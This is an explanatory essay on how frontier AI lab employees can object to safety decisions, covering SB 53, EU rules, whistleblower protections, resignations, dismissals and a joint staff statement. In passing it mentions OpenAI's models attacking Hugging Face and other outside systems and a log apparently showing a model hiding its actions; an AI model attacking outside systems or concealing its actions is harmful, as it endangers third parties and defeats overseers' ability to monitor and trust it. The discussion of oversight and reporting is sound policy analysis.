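California's SB 53 was the first American law to give such promises legal force. In 2024 the state's governor had vetoed a stricter bill and asked a group of academics for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach based on published information, outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. They must publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days. The law also protects some employees who report dangers.

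This helps the researcher because, if her company ignores its own framework, she can now tell its lawyers that it may be breaking the law. New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same text. Both laws also require companies to describe how they review their safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company.

The law sets no minimum standard for the plan, which Delaney and colleagues identify as its weakness. Suppose one lab promises an independent test of every model before internal use, and another promises tests "as appropriate". If both skip a test, only the first has clearly broken its framework. A cautious lawyer will therefore prefer the second wording, although the first is better for safety. The fine is also small, at up to $1 million per violation, which is less than an hour's revenue for a lab that takes in $10 billion a year.

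The researcher also has to check which document the law covers. Anthropic addresses its statutory duties in a separate compliance framework, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy may not be a breach of SB 53. This lets the company make ambitious promises in the policy without risking a fine, but it also means a court may not enforce the promise an employee most wants to cite.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further on what a framework must contain. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. They must state what level of risk they consider acceptable and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risk to be within that level. An objector can hold the company to the level it chose beforehand. Companies that decline to sign must show in some other way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The requirements on internal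 use are loose. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, found that neither SB 53 nor the code specifies what companies should disclose about it.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The accord's subjects include internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Federal legislation may follow, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally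 Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

Internal controls and audits help an objector only if they can affect a release. An employee should therefore ask whether the people who run the controls can withhold approval for a release, and whether the auditors will hear from staff who disagreed with it.

### Is symbolic compliance likely?

All three conditions that Edelman associated with symbolic compliance are present. The law is ambiguous. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. Outcomes also lack clear measures. Every company they assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. And lawyers, auditors and consultants are about to tell companies what compliance means.

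Some checks already concentrate on procedure. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its policy roughly once a year, which "will focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". It can catch a missing signature or a late report, but it would pass a poorly reasoned Risk Report. If a court later accepted that review as proof of care, an employee who had criticised the reasoning would be in the same position as the workers who lost in court because their employers had a harassment policy.

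There are also reasons to expect better results than in employment law. Frontier labs wrote their frameworks before any law required them, partly because their own staff feared the risks. Few companies are involved, and each releases few major models, so a regulator with enough experts could examine every important decision. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would require testing, auditing and outside evaluators working inside companies. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has an interest in rules that also bind his competitors, but he is asking for more verification than SB 53 requires.

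Companies will probably comply quickly with requirements that officials can count, such as documents, teams and auditors, and more slowly with rules that could delay a valuable model. If a lab published a case in which a framework threshold delayed a release its executives wanted, that would be good evidence against this prediction.

### Safety teams compared with responsible-AI staff

Safety teams at frontier labs seem better placed than responsible-AI staff in several ways. Little research has been done inside those labs, so this comparison relies on the known cases and on reasoning about how the two groups' situations differ.

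Safety researchers' clearest advantage is that their skills are scarce. A company that loses a leading safety researcher may lose her to a competitor. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He is describing his own strategy, but labs plausibly compete for such people partly through their safety policies. The advantage may not last. By Anthropic's estimate, which Pistillo and colleagues cite, its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If AI systems can also do much of the safety research, a researcher's threat to leave will carry less weight.

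Wellman and colleagues found that formal authority softens the penalty for objecting on moral grounds. A safety team has some of that authority when a framework requires its approval, but it still faces pressure to launch. The two OpenAI employees who asked for better monitoring could write to top executives, yet the release schedule still determined the outcome.

Frontier labs describe safety as part of their purpose, so a moral argument fits the company's stated mission. Safety researchers can also name the danger openly, whereas some ethics workers avoided even the word "fairness". But executives can use the same mission to justify a launch. A manager at a social media company might tell an objector that a delay would cost too much. A manager at a frontier lab may say that a delay would make the world more dangerous by giving the lead to someone less careful. This argument is harder to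 resist because the objector may have joined the company because they believed it.

Equity makes some employees freer to object and others more cautious. An employee who has sold shares may have enough savings to risk dismissal. But if a delay lowers the share price by 1%, an employee who still holds $3 million in shares loses $30,000, and colleagues with similar holdings lose similar amounts. The prospect of that loss can affect how serious a risk looks, even if nobody threatens them.

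Safety teams are probably at a disadvantage because they are trying to prevent events that have never happened. Responsible-AI staff can often point to people whom a product has already harmed and to a discrimination or privacy law that covers them. SB 53 requires companies to manage catastrophic risk, but no American statute states how likely a catastrophe has to be before a company must stop. A researcher who fears that a model could help someone make a biological weapon cannot wait for a victim, and her evaluations may be inconclusive. Her best argument is that a mistake could be irreversible, which is a good reason to act on weaker evidence than a company would require before fixing an ordinary fault.

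The findings about launch pressure and late involvement are the most likely to carry over to frontier labs, because both problems depend on who controls the schedule, and safety teams rarely do. Low status and a lack of allies are probably less of a problem for safety researchers, at least while their skills are scarce. It is much less certain that they face less risk of retaliation. A famous researcher can leave for another lab within weeks, but a junior colleague on a work visa may be no safer than the engineers Widder and colleagues interviewed.

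## Taking the objection outside: what whistleblower law covers

An employee whose company has overruled her can accept the decision, resign or take the objection outside. If she goes outside, she has to decide who should receive the report, what it should allege and which documents to include. She also has to find out whether the law will protect her, which can depend on those choices. For example, the law may protect a report to a state attorney general but not the same report to a newspaper.

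In this invented case, an engineer maintains the computers that a large Californian lab uses to train its models. She is not on the safety team. In its published safety framework, the lab promises to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons before staff use it extensively. She finds that hundreds of colleagues have been using a new model for three weeks and that nobody has run the test. Her manager agrees that the test hasn't been done but says the safety team will run it after the launch.

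A protected disclosure is a report that an employer cannot legally punish someone for making. Whether the engineer's report would count as one depends on where she works, how she words it and how the lab worded its framework.

### Dangerous but legal

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, covers employees in every industry. An employer may not retaliate against someone who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee needs only reasonable cause for her belief, so she is protected even if she turns out to be wrong. But the law doesn't protect her for reporting a serious danger to the public if she has no reason to think it involves a violation of the law, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains.

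Many other whistleblower laws have the same gap. Bommasani and colleagues pointed out in June 2025 that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings about a "substantial and specific danger" only when they come from government employees. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that federal protections for private-sector workers generally apply to specific kinds of wrongdoing and seldom cover AI safety.

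An employee with a safety concern therefore has a strong reason to connect it to a legal violation. If the engineer tells her manager, "This model may be dangerous and we haven't checked," section 1102.5 probably does not protect her. It probably does if she writes, "We have not run the test our framework promises, and SB 53 requires us to follow the framework." The second message is safer for her but narrower, because the lab can answer it by running the test late, without deciding whether staff should have been using the model at all.

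At a publicly traded company, she might instead recast her concern about biological weapons as a claim that executives misled investors about safety testing, because the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects reports of fraud against shareholders.

### Whom SB 53 protects, and for what

The California Legislature wrote *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) partly to close this gap. The law gives special protection to "covered employees", meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They may report a violation of the law's transparency rules, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if that danger breaks no law.

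Section 1102.5 still protects other employees, and it now covers more of what happens at a lab. A large developer breaks state law if it ignores its own framework, hides a critical safety incident, or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Any employee can report these violations.

It is unclear who counts as a covered employee under SB 53. Critical safety incidents include some thefts of a model's weights, the numbers set in training that make the model work. The Institute for Law & AI says a broad reading could therefore cover everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might cover only part of the safety team. If the engineer's job includes protecting the weights, she can argue that she is covered. SB 53 does not protect contractors, although labs often hire them to run safety evaluations.

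A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to destroy more than $1 billion in property. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A cyberattack that a person directs with the model's help generally does not count, however much damage it does. Hundreds of deaths in separate incidents probably would not count either. A warning about lawful activity by the federal government also does not qualify.

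*California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) argues that the threshold is arbitrary and too hard to prove. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy told the San Francisco Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball". That overstates the difficulty, because the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe in the danger, not proof. Still, nobody can predict with much confidence whether a new kind of accident would injure 40 people or 400. The OpenAI employees who asked for better monitoring of tests would have had to decide whether they feared harm large enough to meet the threshold, and someone who is unsure may keep quiet.

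SB 53 lets covered employees report a foreseeable catastrophe before anything has happened. The San Francisco Public Press also reported that the law protects most warnings only after someone has been hurt, but the statute does not support this reading. Although most kinds of critical safety incident do involve actual harm, the law uses that term to define which employees are covered, not which warnings are protected.

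A covered employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or another covered employee with authority to investigate. It is uncertain whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority, and the law does not explicitly protect disclosures to the press. The attorney general runs a whistleblower hotline and must keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The Institute for Law & AI found no clear mandate for the attorney general to intervene when a company is doing something dangerous but legal.

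### The anonymous channel and the monthly update

SB 53 also requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to set up an internal process for covered employees to report anonymously. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. It must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any who are accused in the report.

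The quarterly rule makes it harder for a middle manager to bury a report. The monthly rule is weaker than it sounds, because it sets no deadline for a decision. A company could write "we are still looking into this" every month for a year, release the model during that time, and arguably comply without resolving the objection.

Reports may not stay anonymous either. The Institute for Law & AI expects that companies will often be able to work out who wrote a report, especially if few people are allowed to use the channel, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them to try. The law lets an employee use the channel in good faith, but protects her against retaliation only if she has reasonable cause. An employee with an honest but poorly founded worry could therefore use the channel correctly, be identified, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished her.

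The engineer may not have access to the channel, because the company has to open it only to covered employees. If she has access and reports a violation of the law through it, section 1102.5 should protect her.

### What an employee can win

An employee who sues under SB 53 must first show that her report probably contributed to the company's decision to punish her, even if it wasn't the main reason. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. This burden of proof helps employees considerably, because a company that wants to get rid of someone can usually find a fault in her work.

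A judge can also order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. The judge must consider whether denying the order would discourage other employees from speaking up. If the employee wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers' fees.

Commentators disagree about whether an employee who suffers retaliation can recover damages. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) describes the relief as limited to injunctions and legal fees. Luskin complains that SB 53 does not specify back pay or damages, while the Institute for Law & AI expects that an employee could claim damages. The institute's reading is more persuasive because SB 53 adds its remedies to those available under other California laws, but an employee deciding whether to risk her salary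 would want a clearer answer. The state can also fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, which would do little to deter a company with revenue above $500 million.

### How the protection became narrower

The bill originally protected more people. The March 2025 version protected every employee of a developer, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), and the San Francisco Public Press reports that early drafts also included contractors and board members. Amendments in the first week of September limited the special protection to covered employees. The Assembly committee listed the removal of contractors among changes made "to address opposition concerns".

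Other changes widened the protection. The March version required a risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, which the final law lowered to 50. The March version also protected reports of false or misleading statements about severe risks, while the final law protects reports of any breach of its transparency rules, most of which legislators added after March.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had worried about trade secrets and bad publicity. He feared that if too many people had protection, more of them would use it unfairly. Three trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, argued in a letter to the legislature that existing law drew a clear line by protecting reports of illegal acts, whereas researchers working on something new often disagree about what is risky. Scott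 Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, said soon after it passed that he could not recall the details of the late amendments. His office declined to say who took part in the discussions.

The worry about trade secrets is a reason to limit who may receive a report, but a weaker reason to limit who may make one, because a contractor who writes to the attorney general reveals no more than an employee would. The argument for a clear line is better, since employers need to know which reports they may not punish. But federal laws already protect employees and contractors who report hazards in aviation, rail and the car industry, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Employers in New York face the same uncertainty, because the state's general law protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety".

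### The European route

The European Union's AI Act relies on the 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which member states have written into their own laws, to protect people who report infringements of the Act. Under the Act's original timetable, this protection began in August 2026. The Directive protects contractors, job applicants and former employees as well as current staff. To qualify, they must have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach of EU law in a field the Directive covers.

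The Directive therefore also depends on a breach of law, but the gap between dangerous and illegal conduct is smaller. It counts conduct that defeats a rule's purpose as a breach, even if the conduct is technically lawful. The AI Act also requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, so neglecting a danger is more likely to be a breach.

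A worker can report inside the company or go straight to an authority. A company with an internal channel under the Directive must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Unlike SB 53, the Directive also protects workers who go public after an authority has failed to act in time, or when they have reasonable grounds to fear an imminent danger to the public.

The AI Act separately lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces much of the Act. An objector who complains this way still relies on the Directive for protection from her employer.

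### Proposals in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. It would also override agreements that force employees into private arbitration, which Luskin says SB 53 leaves in place. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues also mention a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, that includes whistleblower provisions. When they wrote in August 2026, all of these were still proposals.

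Another bill could strengthen or weaken an objector's position. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in mid-September that Senate negotiators wanted to require AI developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, but had not published a text. Such a duty could make some reckless conduct illegal, and existing laws might then protect people who reported it. But the draft would also override state AI laws. If it cancelled SB 53's duty to follow a framework without replacing it, the engineer would no longer have a state violation to report.

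### Contracts that discourage speech

Even when a statute protects a report, an employee may be afraid to send it because of an agreement she signed. A confidentiality agreement forbids her to reveal the company's secrets. A non-disparagement agreement forbids her to criticize the company, and it can apply even if everything she says is already public.

Until May 2024, OpenAI used its exit documents to threaten departing employees with the loss of their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, if they did not sign a non-disparagement agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million. William Saunders, another former employee, told a Senate hearing that the agreement also forbade people to reveal that they had signed it.

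The news site Vox published the terms that month. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Within days the company told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements, and it removed the terms from its exit documents. But the threat could silence people even if OpenAI never carried it out, because an employee with most of her savings in the company could not be sure she would keep them if she spoke.

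In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower law was insufficient because it focused on illegal activity, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. The letter asked AI companies to make four commitments:

1. Do not use agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and do not punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
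2. Provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Let current and former employees raise concerns openly, including with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI said that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and already had an anonymous hotline. The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee decides when the other channels have failed, and publication cannot be undone.

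SB 53 grants only part of what the letter asked for. Its anonymous channel leads to the company's own leaders, with no independent organisation involved. The law bans contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, but it does not mention vested equity. An employee whose lab cancelled her equity because she had gone to the attorney general could argue that this was retaliation, but SB 53 would probably not help her if the lab did it because she had criticised it in a newspaper.

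The law on documents has the same gap. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who wants to report a danger that breaks no law should therefore talk to a lawyer before copying anything. The framework is public, so the engineer would need to add only the model's name, the dates on which staff used it and her manager's reply, and she would have no reason to take code or weights.

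### The skipped evaluation under each law

Suppose the engineer now reports the missing test to the relevant authority. The table also covers the case where the lab had promised only to run tests "as appropriate".

| Law | Is she protected? | Would the vaguer promise change this? |
|---|---|---|
| California's section 1102.5 | Yes, because skipping the promised test breaks SB 53 | Yes. She would probably lose protection, unless the lab had falsely claimed to have run the test |
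| SB 53's rule for covered employees | Only if her job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Yes. She would also need reasonable cause to believe that there was a catastrophic danger |
| New York's general law, if she works there | Yes, if she reasonably believes that the missing test creates a substantial and specific danger | No |
| EU law, if she works there | Probably, if she has reasonable grounds to think the lab has breached the AI Act; her case is stronger after the launch, because the Act mainly regulates models on the market | Not much, because the Act itself requires evaluations |
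| Current federal law | Probably not | No |
| The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | No |

In California, her protection depends largely on a sentence in the lab's own framework, which the lab can change. If the lab makes that sentence vaguer, as a cautious lawyer would prefer, most employees outside the safety team lose protection. The lab does not have to consider that effect when it changes the framework.

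She would have less protection as a contractor. California law would probably not cover her, but EU law and the amendment to the defence bill would.

Under the vaguer framework, her best option in California may be to show a colleague on the safety team what she has found. That colleague is much more likely to be a covered employee, and could report the danger without identifying a violation. But the colleague would have to believe that the danger was catastrophic and be willing to risk reporting it.

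## Resignations, dismissals and joint letters

Besides reporting the missing test to the state, the engineer in the invented case can resign and say why in public, or ask colleagues to sign a letter with her. The lab may dismiss her before she does either.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave (exit) or press it to change (voice). Loyalty is the attachment that makes them try voice before they leave. A credible threat of exit strengthens voice, since managers pay more attention to someone they could lose. But Hirschman also saw that easy exit can deprive an organisation of its most effective critics, because the people who care most about quality tend to be the first to notice a decline and the first to leave.

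This could matter a great deal to a safety review. Suppose a lab has 50 safety researchers, 10 of whom would argue for delaying a doubtful launch. It picks five researchers at random to review each model. The chance that a panel includes at least one of the 10 is about 69%. If five of those 10 resign and the lab replaces them with people who would not argue for a delay, the chance falls to about 42%. The change would not show up in the lab's headcount, which would still be 50.

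Critics who stay at a company can lose their influence too. Hirschman discussed officials who doubted the Vietnam War but remained in President Johnson's administration. Their colleagues let them speak as the resident doubters but discounted what they said because it was predictable. Johnson reportedly greeted one of them as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".

A customer can escape a bad product by switching brands, but a researcher who thinks AI could kill everyone is in as much danger after resigning as before. People who leave frontier labs therefore have a reason to keep arguing from outside.

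### Three resignations

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Sam Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The company dissolved Leike's team. Eleven days after Leike's post, the board created the Safety and Security Committee, which still oversees safety decisions. Leike may have influenced that step, but the board had other reasons to act. Ilya Sutskever had left the same week as Leike, and Vox had just published the terms of OpenAI's exit agreements.

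Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 reached far more people. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought their safety work was inadequate for the pressure the labs were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems. He said that researchers who saw the dangers carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

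Coxon left the industry altogether. He told the news site Axios that he had quit two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested (*Scoop*, 2026). This makes it hard to argue that he was exaggerating the technology's power to raise the company's value, as sceptics often suspect of warnings from AI companies.

Several colleagues supported him publicly while keeping their jobs, so senior safety staff at Anthropic can evidently voice such concerns. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Joe Benton, another safety researcher at the company, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

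Anthropic and OpenAI had not yet answered requests for comment when *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) covered Coxon's resignation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." The blogger paddo notes in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) that Amodei then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. Amodei accepted much of the objection but in effect overruled it. His reason was presumably the one Anthropic gave for dropping its promise to pause, that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead. Coxon had already considered and rejected that argument.

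The most visible effects were political. Within about two days Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. On 12 September Altman promised outside evaluators more access to OpenAI. Coxon may have affected the timing of this promise, but Anthropic had already made a similar move, and both companies were under pressure over their models' attacks on outside systems.

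Coxon's posts drew more than 100 million views within days, while Leike's had drawn 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", reached about one million. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, since most Americans had turned against new data centres by the time Coxon posted. He adds that beliefs can spread because people keep hearing them, whether or not they are true. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore no evidence that he was more right than Sharma. Someone who resigns to change public opinion is also taking a large gamble, because much depends on what else is in the news.

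David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He resigned after three and a half years. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes passages from the essay he published in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, which argued that the company's "culture is broken". Robinson objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing a product, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He argued that this approach guarantees occasional failures, which grow as the models become more capable. He wanted labs to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making aircraft or reactors safe.

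Robinson also explained that he had not stayed to argue for this because he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes". He was among those best placed in the company to see what was going wrong, but he always had a report to write for the next launch. A company can unintentionally absorb objections by keeping its critics fully occupied with documenting its decisions.

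OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company was improving its security, training methods and monitoring, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra five days before the essay, which supports the last claim. But Robinson had complained about how the company staffs and plans its work, which a list of new safeguards does not address. OpenAI also lost someone who could compare a new launch with the previous 12. Robinson, who had worked on safety inside an AI company, came to the discouraging conclusion that much of the incentive for it had to come from outside such companies.

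### Dismissals at Google and OpenAI

When someone resigns, they usually explain why. After a dismissal, there are often two explanations that cannot both be complete.

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team until December 2020. Google had told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. She set conditions for complying, including an explanation of who had objected and why, and said she would agree on a date to leave if Google could not meet them. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, citing an email she had sent to colleagues. Gebru said Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored relevant work.

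More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest. The company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised that the episode had led some staff to question their place at Google, and in February 2021 the company announced changes to how it handled departures and reviewed research. It did not reinstate Gebru. That same month it dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, saying she had moved confidential documents out of the company. The paper appeared in March and probably became far better known than it would have been if Google had not intervened.

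In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its planned "adult mode", a version of ChatGPT that would allow sexual content for adults. Sayidali and colleagues write that the dismissal came within weeks of her objecting to the launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to those concerns and that she had committed sex discrimination against a male employee. She flatly denied discriminating. What happens to adult mode cannot settle which account is right, since an objector could persuade a company to delay or drop a product and still be dismissed for another reason, and a company could launch a product after a fully justified dismissal.

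The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three more people, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had allowed to examine its records of the attack. A week later the three published a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at the company. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) include their accounts of what OpenAI told them and the company's replies.

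| | What the researcher says OpenAI gave as the reason | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | "Talking to METR was my job" |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which implied that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared any, and kept his managers informed of his work with outsiders |
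| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes |

The three also denied being the source of a September article in The Information about a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. They said the leak had harmed their efforts to get companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot monitor.

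OpenAI said of the safety researchers it fired that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, including the one to keep its promise to embed outside assessors.

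### Why outsiders cannot settle the motive

Both sides agree that Korbak talked to METR and that Wang opened the email. They disagree about whether the rules allowed what the researchers did. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues write that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". A dated copy of the rules that applied to Korbak's messages would do much to show who is right, but OpenAI has not published one.

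Even proof that the researchers broke a policy would not establish why OpenAI dismissed them, because a company can dismiss a critic for a real offence that it would have forgiven in someone else. To find out whether OpenAI did so, an investigator would need the messages that broke the policy and records of how the company treated other employees who had done something similar. OpenAI holds that evidence and has ordinary reasons to keep it private, such as the former employees' privacy and the risk of a lawsuit. Those reasons apply whether its case is strong or weak, so its silence is little evidence either way. The researchers have reputations to protect, and they know only what they were told when they left.

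Timing is also weaker evidence than it looks. Safety staff raise concerns as part of their job, so almost any dismissal will come soon after one. Suppose a researcher raises a serious objection four times a year on average, at random times. If the company dismisses her for a completely unrelated reason, the chance that she raised an objection in the previous two months is

1 − e^(−4 × 2/12) ≈ 0.49,

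or about one in two. Dismissals soon after an objection would therefore be common even at a company that never retaliated. They would be common at a company that retaliated often, too.

OpenAI has a reasonable case. Its own staff had complained for years that it protected its research poorly, and a company that answers such complaints will have to enforce its rules on information more strictly. Even someone who gets into an executive's mailbox by accident may find legal advice or other people's personal details there. The researchers' strongest point is that Korbak says OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing, and Balesni publicly invited the company to write to them with any specific concerns. An employer with a good case can usually tell a dismissed employee what they did, even if it tells nobody else. This point does not apply to Wang, who says OpenAI gave her a specific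 reason.

Dismissals can deter colleagues whatever the company's motive was. Suppose another OpenAI researcher wants to send METR an extract from a log that appears to show a model hiding its actions. If a written rule allows staff to send redacted logs with a named manager's approval, she can get approval and send it. If she knows only that three people who worked with outsiders lost their jobs, she cannot tell which of their actions to avoid, so her safest choice is to avoid all of them, including those OpenAI would have welcomed. A promise that nobody loses their job for raising concerns does not help much, because she fears breaking a rule about sharing information.

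The three researchers said that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They no longer worked at the company, and nobody has published a survey that could confirm their claim. But Ali and colleagues found that ethics workers at other companies still cited Gebru as evidence that speaking up was dangerous, so a disputed dismissal can worry people who have never met anyone involved. OpenAI's announcement that it agreed with the three researchers is only a start. It could reduce the fear, without discussing their cases, by doing what they asked and setting out how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

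### Pacing the Frontier

Korbak and his colleagues had been three among thousands of employees, and a company can replace three people, but it would be much harder for OpenAI to replace the 394 employees who, by the researchers' count, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier".

The statement appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Its signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI systems could then improve faster than people could understand or control them. They added that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing frontier development, for which Wang had coined the term "pacing".

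*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the signatory list, which had 1,134 entries on the first day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By 2 August there were 1,324 (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134, nearly a quarter, signed anonymously. Some may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers rather than from their employers.

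In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed the open letter by the first evening, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and Google DeepMind. These shares are small, but senior researchers were overrepresented among the signatories, and many employees may not have had time to consider the letter.

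OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, which required little of them because it included no call for any company to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories and said that "they don't want a pause" but want to have the option later. The statement was therefore not an objection to anything their employers were doing, and a signatory who thought that OpenAI should stop a particular training run could not have cited it to a manager as support.

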